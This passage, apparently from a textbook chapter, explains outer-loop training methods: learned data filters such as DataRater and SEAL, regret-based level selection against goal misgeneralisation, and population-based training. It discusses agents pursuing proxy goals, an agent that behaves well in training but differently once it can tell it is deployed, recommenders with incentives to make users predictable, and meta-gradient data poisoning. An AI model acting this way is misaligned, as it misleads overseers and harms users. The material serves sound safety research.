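An outer loop can also choose which examples the model trains on, without changing the loss or the reward. Developers of language models start from huge collections of text, much of it junk, and usually clean them with hand-written rules, such as dropping every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces such rules with a network that learns what to keep. The designers specify only the result they want, which is a low loss on held-out text.

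### From scores to a filter

The rater is a network with 50 million parameters that takes a text and outputs a score s. Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. The rater scores every text in a batch.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1: wᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ.
3. A language model takes a training step along the weighted gradient Σ wᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on text i.
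4. After two such steps, the outer loop measures the model's loss on held-out text, differentiates through both steps and adjusts the rater to lower that loss.

Engineers then freeze the rater and use it as a filter when they train new models. They score more texts than they need and discard the lowest-scoring share of each batch, so each text is now either kept or dropped.

Calian and colleagues tried looking up to eight steps ahead and found that two worked about as well. But their largest models trained for 48,000 steps, so short-horizon bias could still make the rater undervalue texts whose benefit comes late. To steady the meta-gradient, they trained eight language models of 400 million parameters in parallel and averaged the rater updates computed from each. They also restarted these models from time to time so that the rater was trained on models at different stages.

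### A batch of three texts

Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, work out which examples such an outer loop favours when it looks one step ahead. Let γ be the gradient of the held-out loss after the step, and let aᵢ = γ·gᵢ measure how well text i agrees with it. A positive aᵢ means that training on text i lowers the held-out loss. With softmax weights, the score of text i changes in proportion to

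wᵢ(aᵢ − ā),

where ā is the weighted average of the agreements in the batch. A text's score therefore rises only if the text helps more than the average text does.

An example model has two parameters, e for English and f for French. Both start at 0 and should be 1. An English text has the loss ½(e − 1)² and a French text ½(f − 1)². A garbled text has the loss ½(e + 1)², which pulls e toward −1. The held-out set is 97% English and 3% French, so the outer loss is 0.97·½(e − 1)² + 0.03·½(f − 1)².

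All three scores start at 0, so each text has a weight of 1/3. The English and garbled gradients cancel, and a step of size 0.3 moves the model to e = 0 and f = 0.1. The agreements there are 0.97 for the English text, 0.027 for the French text and −0.97 for the garbled one, with an average of 0.009. A step of size 10 on the scores changes them to 0.96, 0.02 and −0.98. These are the weights after this round and after a second one with the same texts:

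| Text | Starting weight | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Garbled | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The French text loses weight even though training on it lowers the held-out loss in both rounds. By the second round, the heavily weighted English text has raised the average agreement to 0.46, while the French text's is 0.022. A filter that keeps one text in three would discard both the French text and the garbled one. If the held-out set were half French, the weights after one round would be 0.43 for English, 0.41 for French and 0.16 for the garbled text.

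The scores in this example can change independently, while a real rater computes all of them with the same parameters, but texts compete in a similar way. Du, Zhao and Li prove that if the agreements never changed, a single example would end up with all the weight. In practice, an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, which limits the effect. In their experiments with synthetic images, the top example in a batch of 64 or 256 received 5% to 25% of the total weight. This made the outer loop's gradient depend heavily on that example and become very noisy.

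With small batches and raw images as input, the learned selector did no better than training on all the data. Larger batches and more informative inputs, such as an image's position relative to the training and validation data, helped little separately but together gave an average gain of 5.5% over training without selection.

### Compute saved and compute spent

Calian and colleagues trained a separate rater for each of three text collections. The Pile is the least filtered of them, C4/noclean is a lightly filtered web collection, and C4 is its thoroughly cleaned version. They tried five discard rates on a model with 50 million parameters and found that the best rate for it was also the best for models up to 1 billion. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter models, without and with the filter:

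| Collection | Share discarded | HellaSwag accuracy | ARC Easy accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 41.5% → 46.2% | 43.2% → 44.9% | 2.35 → 2.24 |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 35.0% → 36.9% | 38.3% → 36.0% | 3.01 → 2.99 |
| C4 | 10% | 50.3% → 50.8% | 42.1% → 43.2% | 2.95 → 2.97 |

Across the three collections, four model sizes and seven measures, the filter improved 73 of 84 results. Most of the exceptions were on C4, where hand-written rules had already removed much of the junk. The researchers chose the inner models' size and when to stop meta-training partly by scores on four of the benchmarks they later reported. This probably inflates the results only slightly, because they compared only a few options.

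In the best case, training a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered data took 46.6% less compute to match the unfiltered run, including the compute for scoring the texts. This figure leaves out meta-training, which took 58.4% as much compute as one such run. At that rate, the total compute saved would exceed the compute used for meta-training partway through the second run. Larger models would make up for meta-training sooner if the savings hold at sizes well above 1 billion parameters, but the paper includes no tests at those sizes.

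*Alchemist* (2025) later applied the approach to images. It rates training images for text-to-image models and, like DataRater, unrolls only a few training steps.

### Rare languages in an English collection

Calian and colleagues looked at texts from the Pile that their rater scored low. They found wrong character encodings, scanning errors, long stretches of white space, tables of numbers, private SSH keys (which give access to servers) and English in all capitals. They also found multilingual text, and note that the Pile is over 97% English. They do not report how much of the non-English text the filter removes. Apart from the Pile's own held-out text, all the tests are in English, so the results could not have shown much damage to other languages.

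The three-text example suggests a reason for the low scores. The meta-objective is the average loss on held-out text from the same collection, and languages other than English make up less than 3% of that text. Lowering the loss on all those languages by a full point, a very large change, would lower the average by at most 0.03. A filter that dropped them entirely would improve the average if the training steps it freed lowered the loss on English by slightly more than 0.03.

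For the largest model trained on the Pile, filtering lowered the average loss from 2.08 to 2.03. The average would fall by the same amount if the loss on English fell by 0.08 and the loss on everything else rose by 1. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it is consistent with the average. A team would reject such a filter if it were building a model for speakers of many languages, or if it measured the loss separately for each language, just as some fairness criteria measure errors separately for each group.

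Foreign text may have scored low partly because it is hard to predict, not just because it is rare. The rater also gave low scores to lists and tables, which are hard to predict in any language. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second rater on the same collection with held-out text balanced across languages, and compare the scores. In their discussion of limitations, Calian and colleagues warn that held-out data that underrepresents some groups could teach a rater to devalue text relevant to them, but they don't connect this warning to the multilingual examples.

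The standard rater also has no information about the model's progress. In the three-text example, French would become relatively more useful once e was close to 1, because the model would have little left to learn from English text. A fixed score can't reflect that change, so the filter would keep discarding French. Calian and colleagues briefly describe a version that also receives information about the model's current state, and its weights did change during training.

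Changing the held-out data changes what a rater prefers. When the researchers used human-selected conversations as the held-out data for rating fine-tuning data, the rater strongly favoured forums, question-and-answer sites and podcasts. *SkillRater* (2026) trains separate raters for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and mathematics, because a single rater trades these abilities off against each other. The same design could give each language its own rater, though someone would still have to decide how much of the training data each rater selects.

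### A count for every example

DataRater learns a general scoring rule, so it can rate texts it has never processed. Engstrom and colleagues instead give each example its own count, the number of times it appears in the training set. They train a model on the current selection and use exact meta-gradients to estimate whether slightly more of each example would raise or lower the loss on a target set. They then take a random share of the examples, add one copy of those estimated to lower the loss, remove one copy of those estimated to raise it, and train again.

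They tested the method on DataComp-small, a competition in which everyone chooses image-caption pairs from the same pool and trains on them with the same procedure. Their selection beat the previous best by about as much as the previous best had beaten no filtering. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks, and they built their target set from spare examples of the same benchmark tasks. The rules allow this, but it means the selection suits those tasks and may not be the best training data for anything else.

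Engstrom and colleagues also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small language model. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The outer loop adjusted 270,679 counts to fit only a handful of target examples, and they report signs of overfitting. A scoring rule is probably less prone to this, because it can't weight each example independently.

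The same meta-gradients can make training data worse. Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images to raise a classifier's error on new images. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. Calian and colleagues warn that someone could choose a malicious meta-objective, and recommend auditing both the objective and the selected data before releasing a dataset.

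Language models can also search for data filters without a meta-gradient. In *MetaCurate* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proposes filters for records of coding agents at work, and GPT-5.6 Luna scores records and judges pairs of them. The researchers fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter model, typically on 1,000 of the selected records, and test it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

### Safety as the outer measure

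Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model for a particular job. Harmful examples in the new data can undo much of the safety training, and even harmless examples can undo some of it. In *SEAL* (ICLR 2025), Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by choosing which data to fine-tune on. A typical user would be a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on datasets too large to check by hand.

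Let ℓ be the loss on one example, with M examples in a safe set and N in the fine-tuning set. SEAL solves

choose ω to minimise (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(ω); safe example i), where θ*(ω) minimises (1/N) Σ σᵢ(ω)·ℓ(θ; fine-tuning example i).

Here ω contains one number for each fine-tuning example, and σ is a softmax that turns these numbers into weights. After solving the problem approximately, the engineers rank the examples and fine-tune on the highest-ranked share.

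SEAL ranks fine-tuning examples without differentiating through training. In its full form, it trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted fine-tuning data alone and the other on both that data and the safe set. If an example has a loss of 2.0 for the copy trained with safe data and 1.5 for the other, fitting it conflicts with fitting the safe data, so its rank falls. A difficult but harmless example with a loss of 3.0 for both copies keeps its rank.

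The experiments mostly used a version that saves memory by dropping the copy without safe data and treating its loss as zero. In this version, the harmless example is marked down by 3.0 and the conflicting one by only 2.0. The examples Shen and colleagues print are consistent with such a preference for easy text. The top-ranked ones include simple questions with obvious answers. The bottom-ranked ones include a reply that goes along with training a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence about the headquarters of the European University Association. These few examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

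### What the safe set represented

For the main tests, Shen and colleagues built a fine-tuning set from about 90,000 general instructions and answers in the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming data (attempts to provoke harmful answers). The safe set was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples rather than a collection of refusals or human judgements about harm, so the outer loss measured how well the model fitted ordinary SlimOrca text.

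In this experiment, that was a good proxy for safety. About 20% of the fine-tuning set was unsafe, and the researchers discarded 20%. A selector that recognised only which dataset an example came from could therefore have removed almost exactly the unsafe part, without any information about harm.

They then fine-tuned several models and asked GPT-4 to compare each one's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. A score of 50 means that neither was better. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and HH tests both helpfulness and harmlessness. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

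| Fine-tuning data | HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| All data plus a few safety examples | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| SEAL's top 80% | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| SEAL's top 80% plus a few safety examples | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 |

SEAL's win rate was higher than random selection's by an average of 8.5 points for this model and 9.7 points for another, Merlinite-7B. Win rates only compare models, so they don't show how many harmful requests a model would still obey.

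Random selection improved safety as much as SEAL did when Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data for Merlinite-7B. Compared with fine-tuning on all the data, a random 20% raised the safety score by 15.2 points, and SEAL's 20% raised it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on the model used to train the selector. Less fine-tuning does less damage to the original safety training, whichever examples remain. SEAL kept slightly more of the benefit on ordinary tasks, but training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for the fine-tuning itself. When they kept 80% of the data, SEAL had a clear safety advantage, gaining 15.7 or 19.1 points to random selection's 5.0.

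In a test where all the fine-tuning data was benign, SEAL gained only 1.5 points on average over full fine-tuning, and random selection gained 0.8. Random selection scored slightly higher than SEAL on the harmful requests.

### An outside test, and selectors that learn shortcuts

In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) tested SEAL in reverse by fine-tuning models on the 1,000 examples that a selector ranked lowest and measuring how often the models then complied with harmful requests. If the selector is good at finding harmful examples, this rate should be high. The candidate examples came from two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and the outer measure was a set of 100 harmful instructions with safe refusals. This set represents safety more directly than SlimOrca does.

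On average, the models complied with 35.3% of harmful requests after training on SEAL's lowest-ranked examples and 29.3% after training on random ones. Compliance was 42.6% with an existing method that compares each example with reference data by a fixed rule. Du, Li and Yang were promoting their own method, TESS, which reached 53.6%, so independent replication would be useful. Still, SEAL's modest result agrees with the small gains Shen and colleagues found on benign data.

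SEAL's weights are tied to particular examples and can't be applied to new ones. Du, Li and Yang replaced them with a scoring network, which they trained on one dataset and used on the other. The rate was 25.8%, worse than random selection. They attribute this partly to the competition for weight in the three-text example. As a few examples take most of the weight, the network's other scores shrink towards zero and stop separating good data from bad.

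TESS removes this competition. It trains one copy of the model on the candidate data and another on the candidate data plus the outer measure's examples. Each example's label is the difference between its losses under the two copies, and a scoring network learns to predict each label separately. On a mixture of mathematics problems and unsafe texts, the network identified the unsafe texts with about 98% accuracy, both in the mixture it had trained on and in a new one. With the older loss, accuracy eventually fell to around 60%.

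Like the maze agent, a scoring network can also go wrong by learning a feature that happened to accompany the right answer. Du, Li and Yang added an artificial feature that matched the safe or unsafe label in the training data, then reversed the match in new data. Late in training, TESS classified 99.6% of the training examples correctly but only 85.0% of the new ones. With the older loss, accuracy on new examples was 46.3% in TESS's own setup and 32.4% in the setup it was based on.

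In SEAL's main experiment, the scoring network could have used an example's source as a shortcut of this kind, because nearly all the SlimOrca data was acceptable and all the red-teaming data was suspect. A network that had learned to recognise the source would let through a harmful answer written in SlimOrca's style. Researchers could check for this by rewriting some red-teaming examples in that style and seeing whether their ranks rise.

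## Choosing training levels by regret to prevent a wrong goal

A shortcut can also determine what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in random mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated another of the Langosco group's experiments, which used CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. With the coin in the middle, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. These two papers introduced the term goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct in both games, since the agent earned it only for reaching the cheese or the coin.

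### Why a score can't separate the two goals

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner can pass through the same states and take the same actions. Any score calculated from those states and actions is then the same for both mice, whichever reward function it uses, as with the door-seeking and red-seeking agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

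Something other than the score then determines which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026) investigated this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others on two objects in succession. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that preference scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time, although nothing in training had required this consistency.

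Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change their preferences. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, agents mostly followed colour instead of shape.

"Go to the corner" also simplifies what the mouse learned. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks and found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. It seems to have learned both goals, with the maze's layout affecting which one it pursued.

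### Regret as the outer measure

Moving the cheese in some training mazes would break the tie, but someone has to find such mazes without knowing which wrong goal to look for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose using an outer loop to choose the training levels. This loop, called the adversary, favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, whereas DataRater's outer loop favours data that help the model. Dennis and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 as a form of unsupervised environment design.

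The shortfall is the agent's regret. For a policy π on a level x,

regret(π, x) = V*(x) − V(π, x),

where V(π, x) is the policy's expected return and V*(x) is the highest expected return of any policy on that level. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so reaching the cheese in ten steps earns 0.999⁹, or 0.991. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has these returns:

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
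|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, ten steps away | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, ten steps away | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second maze is the only one the mouse needs to learn from, and the only one with high regret. An adversary that looked for low returns instead couldn't tell the second maze from the third. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, about 80% of the mazes it collected in most runs were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. Agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

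### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a policy counts as good enough if its average return is within a slack ε of the best. For the first theorem, returns lie between 0 and 1.

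**Theorem 1** concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose average return in training is within ε of the best possible. In deployment, the same policy pursues the proxy perfectly, and its intended return is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that serves the intended goal badly. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

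Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 100, so α = 0.01, and the slack is ε = 0.02. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an average return of 1, ignoring the small effect of discounting. The corner-seeking mouse finds it in 99 of every 100 mazes, so its average return is 0.99. That is above the threshold of 0.98, so training could stop there. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the corner-seeking mouse's average return drops to 0.10.

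Theorem 1 shows that a wrong goal can pass, but not how likely training is to find one. An α above ε doesn't rule out a wrong goal either. For example, with α = 0.05, a mouse that ignores the cheese in 40% of the distinguishing mazes loses only 0.02 on average.

**Theorem 2** replaces average return with the worst case. The agent now has to solve

choose π to minimise the maximum of regret(π, x) over all levels x.

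A policy within ε of the best solution to this problem is also within ε of the best average return on every possible deployment mix of the same levels. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent observes the whole level, so a single policy could do the best thing in each one. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level.
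3. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is itself at most ε, however often each level occurs in deployment.

In the hundredth maze, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 1, far above 0.02, and the rarity of such mazes doesn't matter. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the result covers every wrong goal that would noticeably lower the return on at least one level. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax-regret solution. If the adversary finds only a mix whose regret is within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

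Theorem 2 comes closer to what people concerned with safety want than any guarantee for a learned optimiser or a shaped reward. But it is still a guarantee about return, so a mouse could satisfy it while seeking something else entirely, provided that this led to nearly the same return on every level in the set.

A small shortfall can also be serious. Suppose a task would yield a return of 0.99 with no agent and 1.00 with the best one. With ε = 0.02, a policy with a return of 0.98 meets the bound but does worse than having no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to such bounds in general because they don't separate suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with the typically far worse result of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

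### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes on a 13×13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to avoid the wrong goal:

| World | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
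| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on detours.

They compared three methods:

- *Domain randomisation*, the ordinary method, draws random levels from a fixed mix.
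- *Robust prioritised level replay* draws levels from the same mix, keeps up to 4,096 with high estimated regret, and trains the agent only on those.
- *ACCEL* also makes random edits to the levels it has used for training, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

The share of distinguishing levels in the mix ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided the wrong goal at a share of 1%, but domain randomisation did not. ACCEL with exact regret values performed well in all three worlds at every share above zero. The other versions failed once distinguishing levels became too rare.

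The agents that did badly on distinguishing levels were still competent. They mostly did well on ordinary levels, and they reached the corner or the dish, or picked up surplus keys, when they should not have.

The regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation on the same hardware, because the adversary needs extra play to score the levels. But training longer with domain randomisation wasn't enough to match the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, training for 1,500 million steps helped when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but when such levels were rarer, the result was still worse than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

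The thresholds of 10% and 1% are specific to these worlds. The researchers made the dish easier to notice by including its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once. When they included the dish's position only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough.

When the mix contains no distinguishing levels, replay has none to keep, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments couldn't create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried edits that moved the cheese at random, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even without distinguishing levels in the mix. But this required the designers to make the cheese's position editable, and in a less familiar task they might not think of the feature that matters.

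The regret-based methods succeeded on average, but some of the agents they trained still failed when the cheese was in certain places. The researchers found these failures by testing individual agents on 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different position.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, but a program could calculate it in these small worlds. For Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. The practical alternative was to estimate regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level minus its current average.

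In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomisation. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a distinguishing level, for a return of nearly 3, but has never opened more than one and now averages one. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is almost 2. In an ordinary level with many chests, the mouse may once have opened three by luck and now average two, which gives an estimate of about 1. The adversary therefore chooses the ordinary level. ACCEL then makes edited copies of such levels, which may be why the bias harmed ACCEL more than it harmed plain replay. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in this world too.

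Here the estimate of regret is itself a proxy, and the outer loop optimises it too hard. The problem also occurs elsewhere. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates in a robot-navigation simulator and found that they tracked the agent's success rate more than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Choosing levels by true regret worked well in settings where the researchers could calculate it.

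They suggest choosing levels by learnability instead, which they define as p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Choosing levels this way beat replay and ACCEL in four sets of tasks, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the method for larger game worlds, where exact regret cannot be computed in practice.

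However, learnability may be a poor defence against a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so p = 0 and the maze's learnability is zero, the same as for a maze with no solution. Regret is highest when the mouse never reaches cheese that it could have reached. Learnability might still pick out such mazes early in training, while the mouse wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the approaches that nobody had studied for goal misgeneralisation.

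Better estimates of regret can take a lot of computation. One method trains a separate policy to near-optimality for every level it scores (*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Even with perfect estimates, the guarantee applies only if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026), and nothing ensures that a large network will reach one.

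### Levels that look alike

The first step in the proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, which most agents outside toy worlds can't do. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with it on the right. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by guessing at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. More training can't lower that regret.

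If the levels also include ordinary mazes in which the goal is worth 0.9, regret in those mazes is at most 0.9. The adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes because their regret is higher, and the agent stops learning. The agent could ignore the goal in every ordinary maze and still be a minimax-regret agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker theorem for such cases. The permitted shortfall becomes ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that the agent can solve, g is 1. The permitted shortfall is then at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the best possible return is 0.9.

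Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to fix the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, minimise the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeat. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, their algorithm did much better than standard regret-based training. They present it as a proof of concept, and running it until it covered every level would be impractical.

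### Outside the training levels

Both theorems concern deployment on levels that were available in training. If no available level separates the cheese from the corner, the two mice have the same regret on all of them, so the adversary can't help. The same applies if a simulator leaves out something that matters in the real world. An agent that can tell the simulator from the real world could behave perfectly in every training level and differently afterwards without contradicting Theorem 2.

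Partial coverage may still help. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each CoinRun level, and their agent reached coins placed anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited the cheese to a small region around the corner, and the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find it in the rest of the maze. No theorem guarantees this kind of generalisation, so engineers would have to test for it each time.

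Another option is to use a language model to identify what else should vary during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), researchers gave a language model a description of the cheese maze. Its output included a warning that the mouse might learn to go to a fixed location and a suggestion to move the cheese during training. The cheese maze was already a published example by then, so this is weak evidence that a language model would identify an unfamiliar proxy.

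The other main assumption is that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels. Regret is calculated from the reward, so if the mouse were wrongly rewarded for reaching the corner, the adversary would help to train a more reliable corner-seeker. A learned reward model adds a risk because the adversary selects unusual levels, where the model is likely to have had little data. If the model wrongly predicts that a high return is possible there, the estimated regret is large and the agent trains on the error. Fluri and colleagues found that a low average error doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. Human judges could check the levels the adversary selects, but that would take time and the judges might also make mistakes.

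Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve with AI capabilities, because more capable systems should also make better adversaries. Such adversaries may well be better at finding levels, but a better search also makes errors in the reward or the regret estimate more damaging, as it did for ACCEL in Keys and Chests.

Whether choosing levels by regret prevents wrong goals still seems untested outside grid worlds. More recently, Brown and Young also used small mazes, but they predicted which goals agents would learn and did not use regret to change those goals. For language-model agents, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses other remedies, such as rewarding individual reasoning steps. It notes that the evidence for such rewards comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

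A coding agent would make a useful test case. Researchers could train it mostly on tasks where a simple habit, such as always editing the most recently changed file, happens to fix the bug. A few tasks would require a different edit, and hidden tests would supply a reliable reward. They could then check whether an adversary finds those few tasks, and whether the agent drops the habit in projects it has never worked on.

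## Population-based training and incentives the designer did not intend

Many deployed systems affect what they will face later. The articles a news recommender shows today influence who visits tomorrow and what those people want to read, and therefore how hard their clicks will be to predict. If an outer loop selects recommenders by how well they predict clicks, it may select ones that make their users more predictable, even if ordinary training wouldn't push them that way.

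### Copying the best learners

Population-based training (PBT) is an outer loop that trains many models at the same time. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Each learner trains for a while with its own hyperparameters, such as its learning rate.
2. The outer loop scores every learner.
3. Learners with low scores discard their parameters and hyperparameters and copy those of a learner with a high score.
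4. The outer loop makes random changes to the copied hyperparameters, and training continues.

The score can be something gradient descent can't optimise directly, such as a standard measure of translation quality.

Copying parameters as well as hyperparameters makes PBT more powerful than ordinary tuning. In one of Jaderberg and colleagues' examples, the score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), and two learners start at θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9. One learner's training loss includes only θ₀ and the other's only θ₁. Trained separately, each can bring only one parameter to zero and finishes with a score of about 0.4. If one learner copies the other's partly trained parameters and then reduces the remaining one, its score can approach 1.2.

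PBT favours whichever learner is ahead at the moment, so it has a short-horizon bias. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that PBT therefore does worse than a good hand-tuned learning-rate schedule.

Developers can also use PBT on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a small model by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as logic puzzles and coding. Their outer loop adjusts the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the choice of reinforcement-learning objective. Because scores on small validation sets are noisy, it replaces a learner only if it has fallen well behind the best one. On all four benchmarks, the population did better on average than eight independent runs with the same compute.

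Xu and colleagues scored their learners on a fixed set of validation tasks, so no learner could make its later tests easier. PBT becomes riskier when a model's outputs affect the data that the outer loop uses to score it.

### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose half of a news site's visitors are sports fans, whose clicks a recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other half have varied tastes, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second group stops visiting, accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

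*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this kind of change *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes the data it receives by making collisions rarer. But the recommender's designers wanted better predictions for the visitors they already had, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

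Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe a learner's incentives:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent.
- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

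A classifier, for instance, has an incentive to memorise the test set, because that would improve its score. Researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour it would encourage, so a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident. It also has no incentive to keep their tastes fixed, which is an advantage because people should be free to change their minds.

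Krueger and colleagues mainly argue that adding an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss or reward stays the same. They made their tests simple so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Cooperate or defect

In the main test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. These are its rewards:

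| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

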